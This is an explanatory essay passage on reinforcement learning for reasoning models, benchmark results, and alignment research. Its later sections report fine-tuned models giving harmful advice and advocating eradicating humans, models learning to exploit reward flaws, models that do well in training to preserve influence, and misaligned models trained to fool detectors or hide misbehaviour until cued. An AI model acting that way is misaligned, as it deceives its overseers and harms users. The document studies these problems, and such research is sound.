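In the two GPQA rows, GPT-4o did about equally well on physics and biology, but the improvement was 33 percentage points in physics and only 8 in biology. A likely explanation is that physics questions more often require a long calculation, while biology questions depend more on facts, which practice at reasoning does not supply.

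The figures don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because OpenAI gave o1 the maximum thinking time in most of these tests and did not publish the model's size or training computation. OpenAI reported that accuracy on AIME rose steadily with the logarithm of both the computation used for reinforcement learning and the computation used for answering. Filtering raised accuracy further, to 93% on AIME when a learned scoring function picked among 1,000 answers to each question.

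*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison, reporting results for one model before and after reinforcement learning. The model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for each token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The researchers applied reinforcement learning without first training on demonstrations, using one reward for a correct final answer and another for the required format. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and choosing each answer by a vote among several attempts raised it to 86.7%.

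The training run had 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of 5.3 million attempts. Even if every attempt had reached the maximum length, the total would have been about 211 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the number used in pretraining. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token than pretraining, because the model has to generate the text before it can learn from it, but at these lengths it was still a small addition.

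The reinforcement learning was cheap partly because the base model was already fairly good. If every training question had been as hard for it as the average AIME question, 93% of the groups of 16 attempts would have contained at least one correct answer. Guo and colleagues say that the base model could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select because its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code. The data also included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, although the researchers had not added them deliberately.

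Longer answers account for some of the gain. After 8,200 steps, the researchers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The trained model therefore differs from the base model in how much it computes per question as well as in what it has learned.

The gains depended on what the reward measured. After training on verifiable answers alone, the model did well at mathematics, but its win rate on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chat quality, was only 24.7%. DeepSeek-R1, the finished model, went through several more stages. The last stage added rewards for helpfulness and raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 62.1% to 87.6%, but raised AIME accuracy only from 78.1% to 79.8%. AlpacaEval and the training data for the helpfulness reward both relied on judge models, so part of this improvement may reflect preferences that the two judges share.

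### The dispute over pass@k

Reinforcement learning may only make a reasoning model more likely to give solutions that its base model could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but their base models solved more when k was large. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied had not taught the models new ways of reasoning, but that imitating a stronger model could.

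The curves cross when training makes a model much more reliable on some problems but stops it from occasionally solving others. The trained model is then more useful than the original for someone who wants one answer, but less useful for someone who can check a thousand answers.

Ordinary fine-tuning, without a reward, can also have this effect. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned on written solutions in 2021, single-attempt accuracy kept rising for many passes through the data, but the share of problems solved within 100 attempts peaked after a few passes and then fell. This is another example of the conflict between loss and coverage. The team stopped after two passes so that the verifier would have varied solutions to choose from.

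*ProRL* (2025), a study by researchers at NVIDIA, challenged the conclusion with a much longer training run on a wider range of tasks. Its trained model beat the starting model at large k as well, and solved some problems that the starting model failed in every attempt. The advantage was greatest where the starting model was weak. This counts against a general claim that reinforcement learning cannot extend what a model solves, but it does not contradict the measurements of Yue and colleagues, who tested different models and shorter training. The starting model may also have had a small chance of solving the problems it failed in every attempt.

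Another reply is that a base model can get a high pass@k through lucky guesses, without solving much. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. On this measure, the trained model it examined kept its advantage at large k. A language model judged the reasoning, so the result depends on how reliably that model can spot a flawed argument. Guessing is also a much weaker explanation in programming, where a random program almost never passes a test.

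Pass@1 estimates what a user gets from a single answer, while pass@k estimates what a developer could get with k attempts and a perfect checker. Pass@k is therefore the right measure for deciding whether best-of-N could replace training. For example, a version of o1 trained further on programming could find much better solutions than it could identify as its best. OpenAI reports that it scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with 50 submissions per problem, and 362 points, above the threshold for a gold medal, with 10,000.

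A test of whether training taught a method of reasoning has to score the reasoning as well as the final answer. Even then, giving both models the same number of attempts, k, does not give them equal computation. Reasoning models usually write much longer answers, so a fairer test might give the base model more attempts. The evidence so far suggests that short runs of reinforcement learning mostly make existing solutions more frequent, sometimes while making rarer ones less frequent, and that long runs on varied problems can do more than this.

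### ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of tests that are fairly easy for people but were long very hard for language models. In the original version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorised answers are of limited use. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, reports that scores rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, while pretraining grew enormously.

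Reasoning training did not produce an immediate breakthrough. When ARC Prize tested o1 with the same software it had used for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the scores were modest compared with o1's results in mathematics and programming. Scores rose sharply in December 2024 with a preview of OpenAI's next model, o3. Later models have nearly solved the original test. A third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions.

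| Test | System and date | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o, 2024 | 5% | No reasoning training |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, December 2024 | 75.7% | Lower computation setting |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, December 2024 | 87.5% | 172 times as much computation |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | 98% | $0.52 per task |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 97.5% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 0.50% | Best score at release |
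| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.16% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | Standard software |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 99.9% | Context management designed by OpenAI |

Selection on the target is only one possible reason for these gains. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, so it had already seen the format. The preview also used a great deal of computation, though increasing it by a factor of 172 added only about 12 points. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% on the same day with different software around the model. ARC Prize uses the lower score for comparisons with other models. Companies don't publish enough about their training to show how much of the remaining progress came from better pretraining, reinforcement learning or practice on similar puzzles.

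Pretraining may also have contributed during the years of low scores. A puzzle counts as solved only if every cell of the grid is correct, so accuracy per cell can improve a good deal before the score rises, as with long answers that have to be right in every token. Base models may therefore have been getting better at the puzzles before their scores improved, which would have made the first successes easier for reinforcement learning to find.

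### What it costs to scale reinforcement learning

The first increases in reinforcement learning took little computation because developers had used so little before. In October 2025, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies trends in AI, estimated how quickly the computation needed would grow, using the slopes of charts that OpenAI had published for o1 and o3. For o1, 100 times as much computation in reinforcement learning raised accuracy on AIME from about 33% to 66%. For o1 and o3 together, a 10,000-fold increase raised it from about 26% to 88%.

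In both charts, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds about 16 percentage points. Raising the score from 20% to 80% would then take roughly 4,000 to 7,500 times as much reinforcement learning, and Ord's rule of thumb gives 10,000. Letting the model think longer produced the same improvement with only about 100 times as much computation at the time of answering. Ord concludes that increasing reinforcement learning tenfold improves performance about as much as letting a model think three times as long.

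What a tenfold increase costs depends on how large reinforcement learning already is compared with pretraining:

| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pretraining computation | After a tenfold increase | Growth in total training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 10,000% | 9.2 times |

The early increases required almost no extra computation by this measure, and they saved users from paying for longer answers. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 already used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, which is the level in the third row. Ord expected other companies to reach that level soon, and he expected the gains that needed little extra computation to end there.

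His more dramatic estimate is that reinforcement learning would need a million-fold increase in computation to match one step between generations of GPT models. He assumes that each generation used about 100 times as much pretraining computation as the last, that a 100-fold increase in pretraining is worth about a 1,000-fold increase in thinking, and that reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking does for the same improvement. Errors in these assumptions multiply, so the estimate is much less certain than the slope on AIME.

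The slope comes from one company's charts, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of the o1 charts. It also assumes a fixed method, which has been a poor assumption before, as with the projection of 10^16 parameters for school mathematics. As Ord himself points out, the two kinds of computation are hard to separate, because much of the value of reinforcement learning comes from teaching a model to use longer thinking. The gains on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 came after his estimate, but they can't be used to test it without figures for the computation behind them.

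Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied the question with more than 400,000 GPU-hours of their own experiments. They fitted accuracy to an S-shaped curve in the computation C:

accuracy = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, while others mainly affected how quickly the model approached it. The early part of a run predicted the rest well, in one case up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

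Going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes 16^(1/B) times as much computation, where B is the steepness of the curve. That is 16 times as much if B is 1 and about 10,000 times as much if B is 0.3. Ord's figure would correspond to a very shallow curve. But the two estimates are not directly comparable, because Khatri and colleagues measured accuracy on new problems from the collection used for training, and accuracy on competition problems may improve more slowly. The curve also has a ceiling, which a straight line through the middle of the data does not show.

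### Training a model to match stated probabilities

For some targets, direct training is cheap and needs no reward. If someone asks a language model for a random number between 1 and 10, the model should choose each number a tenth of the time, but most models strongly prefer a few favourites. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, to match stated probabilities. (Calibration here means producing outputs at the right frequencies, not knowing how likely one's answers are to be true.)

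Each training prompt asked for one number from a named distribution, such as a normal distribution with a given mean and spread. One method trained the model to match the correct probability of every possible next token, by minimising the KL divergence between the correct probabilities and the model's own. For example, suppose each digit is a token and the answers 12, 15 and 30 should have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The first digit should then be 1 half the time and 3 half the time. After a 1, the next digit should be 2 with probability 0.4 and 5 with probability 0.6.

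The other method trained the model with the ordinary predictive loss on numbers drawn from the distribution. This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the distribution's, so here it is a direct measure of the target rather than a proxy for it. One draw carries much less information than the full set of probabilities, and the researchers used about ten times as many updates with this method. When they gave both methods the same number of updates, however, the results were statistically indistinguishable.

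To measure the error, Baldelli and colleagues sorted 1,000 of the model's numbers, compared them with what the distribution should produce, and took the average difference. They divided this difference by the width of the range that holds the middle 90% of the distribution. A model that always answered 50 when asked for a uniform number between 0 and 100 would have an error of 25/90, or 0.28. Training reduced the error by a median factor of two to four, both for new settings of the 24 types of distribution used in training and for 12 types that the models had not trained on. Some of the new types were similar to the training types, but others were quite different, such as a distribution with four separate peaks.

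The training changed only a small set of added parameters and, under the first method, took fewer than 200 updates. It also affected how the models responded to requests in ordinary language. When asked for a random city or animal, the trained models spread their probability over 10 to 100 times as many first tokens as before. In earlier work, frontier models could turn random input from a user into a sample from a given distribution, but failed to sample from it directly. Those models, at least, seem to have lacked the tendency to sample correctly, not the mathematical knowledge.

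Some models became worse at arithmetic, to varying degrees, though their ability to predict ordinary text was largely unchanged. For picking random numbers alone, a program that calls a random number generator would be simpler and exact. The training is more useful for requests such as naming a random city, where nobody can list all the valid answers in advance.

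## What else changes when a model is selected for one property

Training language models to pick random numbers made some of them worse at arithmetic, which nobody had selected for. Breeders call this kind of side effect a correlated response. Such effects matter most for alignment, which here means that a model does what its makers intend in both tested and untested situations. Developers can select only on behaviour they observe, but what the model does in other situations depends on the mechanism that produces the observed behaviour.

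### Different mechanisms with the same score

Suppose a very simple model has to learn a formal tone for medical advice. It computes

formality = w₁ × advice + w₂ × medicine

where "advice" is 1 if the user wants advice and "medicine" is 1 if the question is medical. Every training example is a request for medical advice with a target of 1, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent from zero raises both weights equally, because both inputs are 1 in every example, and it stops at 0.5 each. When someone asks for cooking advice, the model is then half formal. Weights of 0 and 1 would confine the formal tone to medicine and fit the examples just as well, but they lie farther from the starting point, at a distance of 1 instead of 0.71. Adding some cooking questions with a target of 0 would lead training to them.

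Hubinger and colleagues described a more worrying version in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), in which a model searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own. Such a model is proxy-aligned if its objective differs from the training objective but correlates with it during training. A robot trained to clean floors might pursue sweeping, with clean floors as a by-product, or it might pursue dust in its bag, with cleaning as a means of getting it. Both robots clean a dusty floor. Once it is clean, the first might scatter the dust again so that it can keep sweeping, and the second might suck the soil out of a potted plant. This kind of proxy is a goal inside the model, whereas predictive loss and test scores are quantities that developers optimise from outside.

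Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward need not become a model's goal. Each update strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded answer. Those computations may come to include seeking a high score, but the training method does not guarantee it.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agrees in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that training on a reward does not generally produce a model motivated by reward. But he adds that, at some level of capability, models with very different motives would all do well in training, because doing well preserves their influence over the world. A model's good performance in training would then be weak evidence of its motives. The model would have to know it is in training and care about what happens afterwards, so this is a concern about capable models more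 than a general property of gradient descent.

### The comparison with natural selection

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, rely heavily on a comparison between AI training and natural selection. They make this comparison in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

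Yudkowsky and Soares's first premise is that selection produces the easiest mechanism that works. Squirrels hoard nuts by instinct because their ancestors had to survive the winter before they had brains that could understand and plan for it. Similarly, they think gradient descent reinforces whatever most easily improves the score. In their example, developers often rewarded models for flattering answers, and the models seem to have acquired an impulse to flatter instead of a goal of helping.

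They also hold that the training data are ambiguous. If developers reward answers that people call helpful, a model that tries to help and a model that tries to get people to call it helpful can both earn the reward. This premise is hard to dispute, since the answers that raters approve of are often the helpful ones.

The last step in the argument is that proxies fail when a system gains new options. A taste for sugar led human ancestors to nutritious food, but now that people can manufacture sweets, the tastiest foods are often unhealthy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to satisfy its own drives in ways that leave no room for what people value. Experiments on overoptimisation support the general idea that a proxy can fail when it is optimised strongly, but they do not show that the result would be so extreme. The comparison with evolution cannot show this either, because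 it rests on only one species with advanced technology.

Another weakness of the comparison with evolution is that natural selection and gradient descent act on different things. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that animals learn a great deal during their lives, but this learning is lost when a generation dies, and natural selection only slightly shifts the balance of inherited traits. Gradient descent changes the parameters that contain what a model has learned, so each update builds on the last. Pope was discussing sudden gains in ability, but the difference also matters for motives, because developers can correct learned behaviour directly.

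| | Natural selection | Selective breeding | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the conditions | Nobody | The breeder | The developer |
| What selection or training changes | Which genes are common | Which genes are common | The model's parameters |
| What an individual has learned | Lost at death | Lost at death | Kept in the parameters |

A related objection is that a language model learns concepts such as honesty and harm from text before post-training begins, so post-training may be able to use them. Evolution had to use taste buds because early animals had no concept of nutrition to which it could attach a reward.

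Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that a model can understand friendliness well enough to predict friendly people without becoming friendly, just as a person can predict what a drunk will say without getting drunk. They also think the differences between gradient descent and evolution make friendliness even less likely. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, which forces evolution toward compact solutions, and caring about one's friends is a compact way to seem like a good friend. Llama 3.1 405B, at two bytes per parameter, holds about 810 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times as much. It has room for a huge number of separate conversational patterns, which makes a general trait such as honesty less necessary.

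The first reply is correct, but it shows only that a concept may fail to guide behaviour. The second depends on whether gradient descent tends to produce many separate patterns rather than one general change, and researchers can test this.

### The comparison with selective breeding

Christiano considers animal breeding a better comparison for training than natural selection, because developers can deliberately shape training. He thinks people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. He finds it plausible that the breeding would fail only at a level far beyond current human abilities if the smartest of the friendly people carefully ran it at every stage. He presents this as a much more tentative conclusion than the one people draw from natural selection.

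Later advocates of the comparison point to dogs. Breeders chose dogs' living conditions as well as which dogs reproduced, much as developers choose training text and rewards. Most breeds rarely attack people without provocation, and the exceptions are mainly breeds bred for aggression. Gradient descent should be more precise than breeding, because it calculates a useful change to every parameter from each batch of examples, while a breeder has to wait for helpful variation to appear. On this view, developers who keep checking and correcting a model as it becomes more capable have good reason to expect its friendly behaviour to persist.

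Critics answer that breeders control only the traits they check. Breeders selected bulldogs and pugs for their faces, and the dogs ended up with trouble breathing. Natural selection can also leave traits unchecked. A tiger's orange coat is conspicuous to people but not to its prey, which cannot easily tell orange from green. The coat was selected for how it looks to prey, not for how it looks to other animals. A developer's tests may similarly miss properties they were not designed to check. Breeders also begin with a familiar animal whose traits vary within fairly narrow limits, whereas much less is known about how a language model produces its behaviour.

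This objection gives good reason to expect side effects, but it does not establish that they will be harmful. Many mechanisms could pass the same tests, but training favours those that are simple for the network and easy to reach from its current parameters, so the number of bad mechanisms reveals little about how likely they are. Both sides need to know which mechanism is easiest to reach when several fit the data, and experiments on narrow fine-tuning give some direct evidence.

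### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw the user had not asked for. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues mention cases where it told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humans. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's.

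According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the effect did not appear in control models trained on secure code, or in those trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause it. It apparently mattered that the examples showed an assistant harming a user who had asked for ordinary help.

Other researchers have produced the effect with incorrect advice on many subjects, and with reinforcement learning in which models learned to exploit flaws in their rewards. The second case is especially relevant to direct selection because a developer who accidentally reinforces programs that cheat on tests may also change how the model behaves outside programming.

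The reported rate of misalignment is less certain than the existence of the effect. Usually, a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The rate depends on the judge, the thresholds and the questions, and many studies use fewer than ten questions. A model may also give bad answers because fine-tuning has damaged its abilities, and this method does not clearly distinguish those answers from misaligned ones.

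Domingues and colleagues built a larger test to address these problems. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and used 3,202 items to measure eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They removed items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data, so a model trained on insecure code was not scored on writing malware. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. Two judge models scored ten responses to each open-ended prompt.

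The controls showed almost no broad misalignment, which is good evidence that the bad answers in the training data cause the effect. But models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in different ways. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that training on insecure code tended to produce models that sought control and violated privacy, while training on incorrect advice produced directly harmful recommendations. A single rate therefore may not show what selection has changed. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so their study does not measure how much the kinds of misbehavior vary between runs.

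*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment, but its results were highly sensitive to apparently minor features of the training data. A handful of good examples seemed to restore good behaviour almost at once, but most of this recovery came from differences in response length. Once the lengths matched, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery, so neither the damage nor the repair can be assumed to be permanent.

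### Why the side effect is broad

To give bad medical advice but behave well otherwise, a model has to learn both to behave badly and to do so only when the subject is medicine. Training never rewards the restriction, because all the examples are medical. The same gap in the data made the model in the formality example half formal about cooking.

Soligo and colleagues tested this idea by comparing broadly misaligned models with narrowly misaligned ones. To get the narrow kind, they had to add a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the broad solution was much easier to achieve, as measured by efficiency and stability. It fitted the training data better for a change of a given size, and disturbing the parameters damaged it less. *Follow the Gradient* describes related findings that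 different harmful datasets lead to a shared direction in the model's activations, and that this direction has more influence on predictions of pretraining text.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether changing the learning rate schedule could improve the outcome. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on other subjects. The differences were small and shrank as they evaluated more answers. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose as the loss on the narrow data fell. These results agree with those of Soligo and colleagues, but the experiments cover only a few kinds of schedule. Penalising changes in behaviour on other subjects is also a much more direct way to find a narrow solution.

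These findings are relevant to the claim that gradient descent will store many separate patterns. At least in these experiments, it produced a broad change rather than a narrow one, even though the model had ample capacity for both. This could help developers if good behaviour in one setting spreads as easily as bad behaviour does. It also means that a flaw in a small part of the training data can have wide effects.

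How well a model already performs a task may affect how far misalignment spreads. In a synthetic setting, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) measured an aligned model's accuracy on six tasks, then trained it on bad answers from one subject at a time. Misalignment spread further to other subjects on tasks the model had learned well. This may be because a well-learned task uses mechanisms that the subjects share, but harder tasks may also be harder to corrupt. Six tasks are too few to tell us much about how strong the relation is.

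Another explanation for emergent misalignment is that narrow training removes earlier safety training without teaching the model anything new about being harmful. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposed this and compared the base, instruction-trained and insecure-code versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. If this were the whole explanation, the misaligned model should behave much like its base model, but Zhang and colleagues found only a weak resemblance. Across five models and 1,414 ordinary user questions, a question's harmlessness scores before instruction training and after harmful fine-tuning had an average correlation of 0.30, so one score accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other.

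Zhang and colleagues also trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most popular ones caused some. Erosion can explain the effect of the popular answers more easily than the model learning harmful intent can. Both mechanisms probably contribute, in proportions that depend on the data.

### Forgetting under imitation and reward

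Forgetting is a simpler side effect than misalignment, and researchers can measure it by repeating old benchmarks after training a model on a new task. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025) used this method to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in language models and robot-control models. When the two methods did similarly well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the models' earlier abilities. The amount of forgetting depended closely on the KL divergence between the trained and starting models, measured on prompts from the new task.

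Two models can succeed equally often but diverge from the starting model by different amounts. Suppose the starting model solves a problem by method A 45% of the time and by method B 5% of the time, and otherwise fails. A model that keeps only the successes, in their old proportions, uses A 90% of the time and B 10%. It always succeeds, and its divergence from the starting model is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A model that perfectly imitates demonstrations that all use method B also always succeeds, but its divergence is ln 20, or 3.0 nats.

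Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions closer to the original model because it trains on answers the model itself has written. Demonstrations can come from any source, and training on them may move the model far from its usual behaviour. Supervised training can have the same advantage without a reward. In a small controlled task, Shenfeld and colleagues chose supervised examples that solved the problem with as little divergence from the original model as possible, and training on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

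A small divergence is much weaker evidence that a model has stayed safe than that it has kept its abilities. Suppose a starting model gives a harmful answer to one question in 1,000, and training raises this to one in 20. The rate has risen fiftyfold, but the divergence is only 0.15 nats when computed over the two outcomes, harmful and harmless. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the loss of abilities, so their result does not contradict the cases in which reinforcement learning produced broad misalignment. A model can lose a rare safety property while keeping almost all its knowledge, so a developer who wants to preserve that property has to test for it.

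### Training on an alignment test or holding it back

A developer who has a test for alignment can use it as part of training or reserve it for choosing among finished models. Which is better depends on how many candidates are aligned and how well the test tells them apart. By Bayes' rule,

odds of alignment after passing = (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models) × odds of alignment before the test

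Suppose half of all candidates are aligned, and 95% of the aligned ones and 20% of the rest pass a test. Out of 1,000 candidates, 475 aligned and 100 misaligned ones pass, so 83% of those that pass are aligned. The developer needs to test about 1.7 candidates, on average, to find one that passes.

If training on the test makes all candidates pass equally often, the developer can no longer use the test to distinguish aligned candidates from misaligned ones. In that case, training on the test is the better choice only if it raises the share of aligned candidates from 50% to more than 83%. The table shows some intermediate cases. The figures are invented because nobody has reliable values for real models.

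| Use of the test | Candidates that are aligned | Aligned ones that pass | Misaligned ones that pass | Aligned among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held back | 50% | 95% | 20% | 83% |
| Held back, with a poor training method | 5% | 95% | 20% | 20% |
| Trained on, modest improvement | 70% | 99% | 60% | 79% |
| Trained on, larger improvement | 80% | 99% | 60% | 87% |
| Trained on, no improvement and a misleading test | 50% | 60% | 90% | 40% |

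Matt MacDermott argued in a 2025 post that validating models against a misalignment detector is very different from training against it. When the detector only decides which finished models to keep, a misaligned model passes only if it happens to fool the detector. When a model is trained against the detector, every update pushes it toward passing by whatever change is easiest. A misaligned model that fails may be close, in its parameters, to a misaligned model that passes and much farther from an aligned one, so training could teach it to pass without making it aligned.

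Filtering also exerts much less selection pressure than training does. With the figures above, 57.5% of candidates pass, so keeping only those moves the distribution over candidates by ln(1/0.575), or 0.55 nats. Training can apply the same test thousands of times and change the model each time.

Defenders of training on the test reply that closeness in the parameters does not determine where training will go. The rest of the training objective may already favour one kind of model so strongly that a small extra reward changes little. The test may also help most early in training, when the model cannot yet fool it. If the model's early tendencies persist as it becomes more capable, training on the test could produce many more aligned models, even if all the finished models pass. By the same argument, a test held back until the end may be least reliable when the developer finally uses it.

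The quality of the test matters too. If the test rewards models for reporting few mistakes, an honest model with minor faults may fail because it reports them, while a dishonest one passes by leaving its faults out. The last row of the table shows a case where this leaves the developer worse off than picking a candidate at random.

Training on the test can also be the better choice when a developer can afford only one full run. Holding the test back, as in the first row, would leave them with no acceptable model 42.5% of the time, and they may then be tempted to release the failed model anyway. If the method is poor and only 5% of candidates are aligned, a model that passes the held-back test would be aligned just 20% of the time, even with unlimited retries. Training on the test would then be better if it raised the aligned share above 20%.

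Retries are also less useful than they seem. Candidates from the same developer have much in common, so a failure is better treated as evidence against the training method than as a reason to run it again. Suppose a method is equally likely to be good, producing aligned models 90% of the time, or bad, producing them 10% of the time. The first candidate has a 50% chance of being aligned, which rises to 83% if it passes. If it fails, the chance that the method is good drops to 15%, and a second candidate from the same method that passes has only a 57% chance of being aligned.

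This is a reason to use a good test on cheaper trial runs, to find which training methods tend to produce aligned models before committing to an expensive run. Developers can also train on some tests and hold others back, if the two sets differ enough. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which some remedies for emergent misalignment only concealed it. The models passed standard evaluations but still misbehaved when the prompt contained certain cues. They would also have passed a held-back test that used the same standard questions, but a test that varied the context would have been more likely to reveal the misbehaviour.
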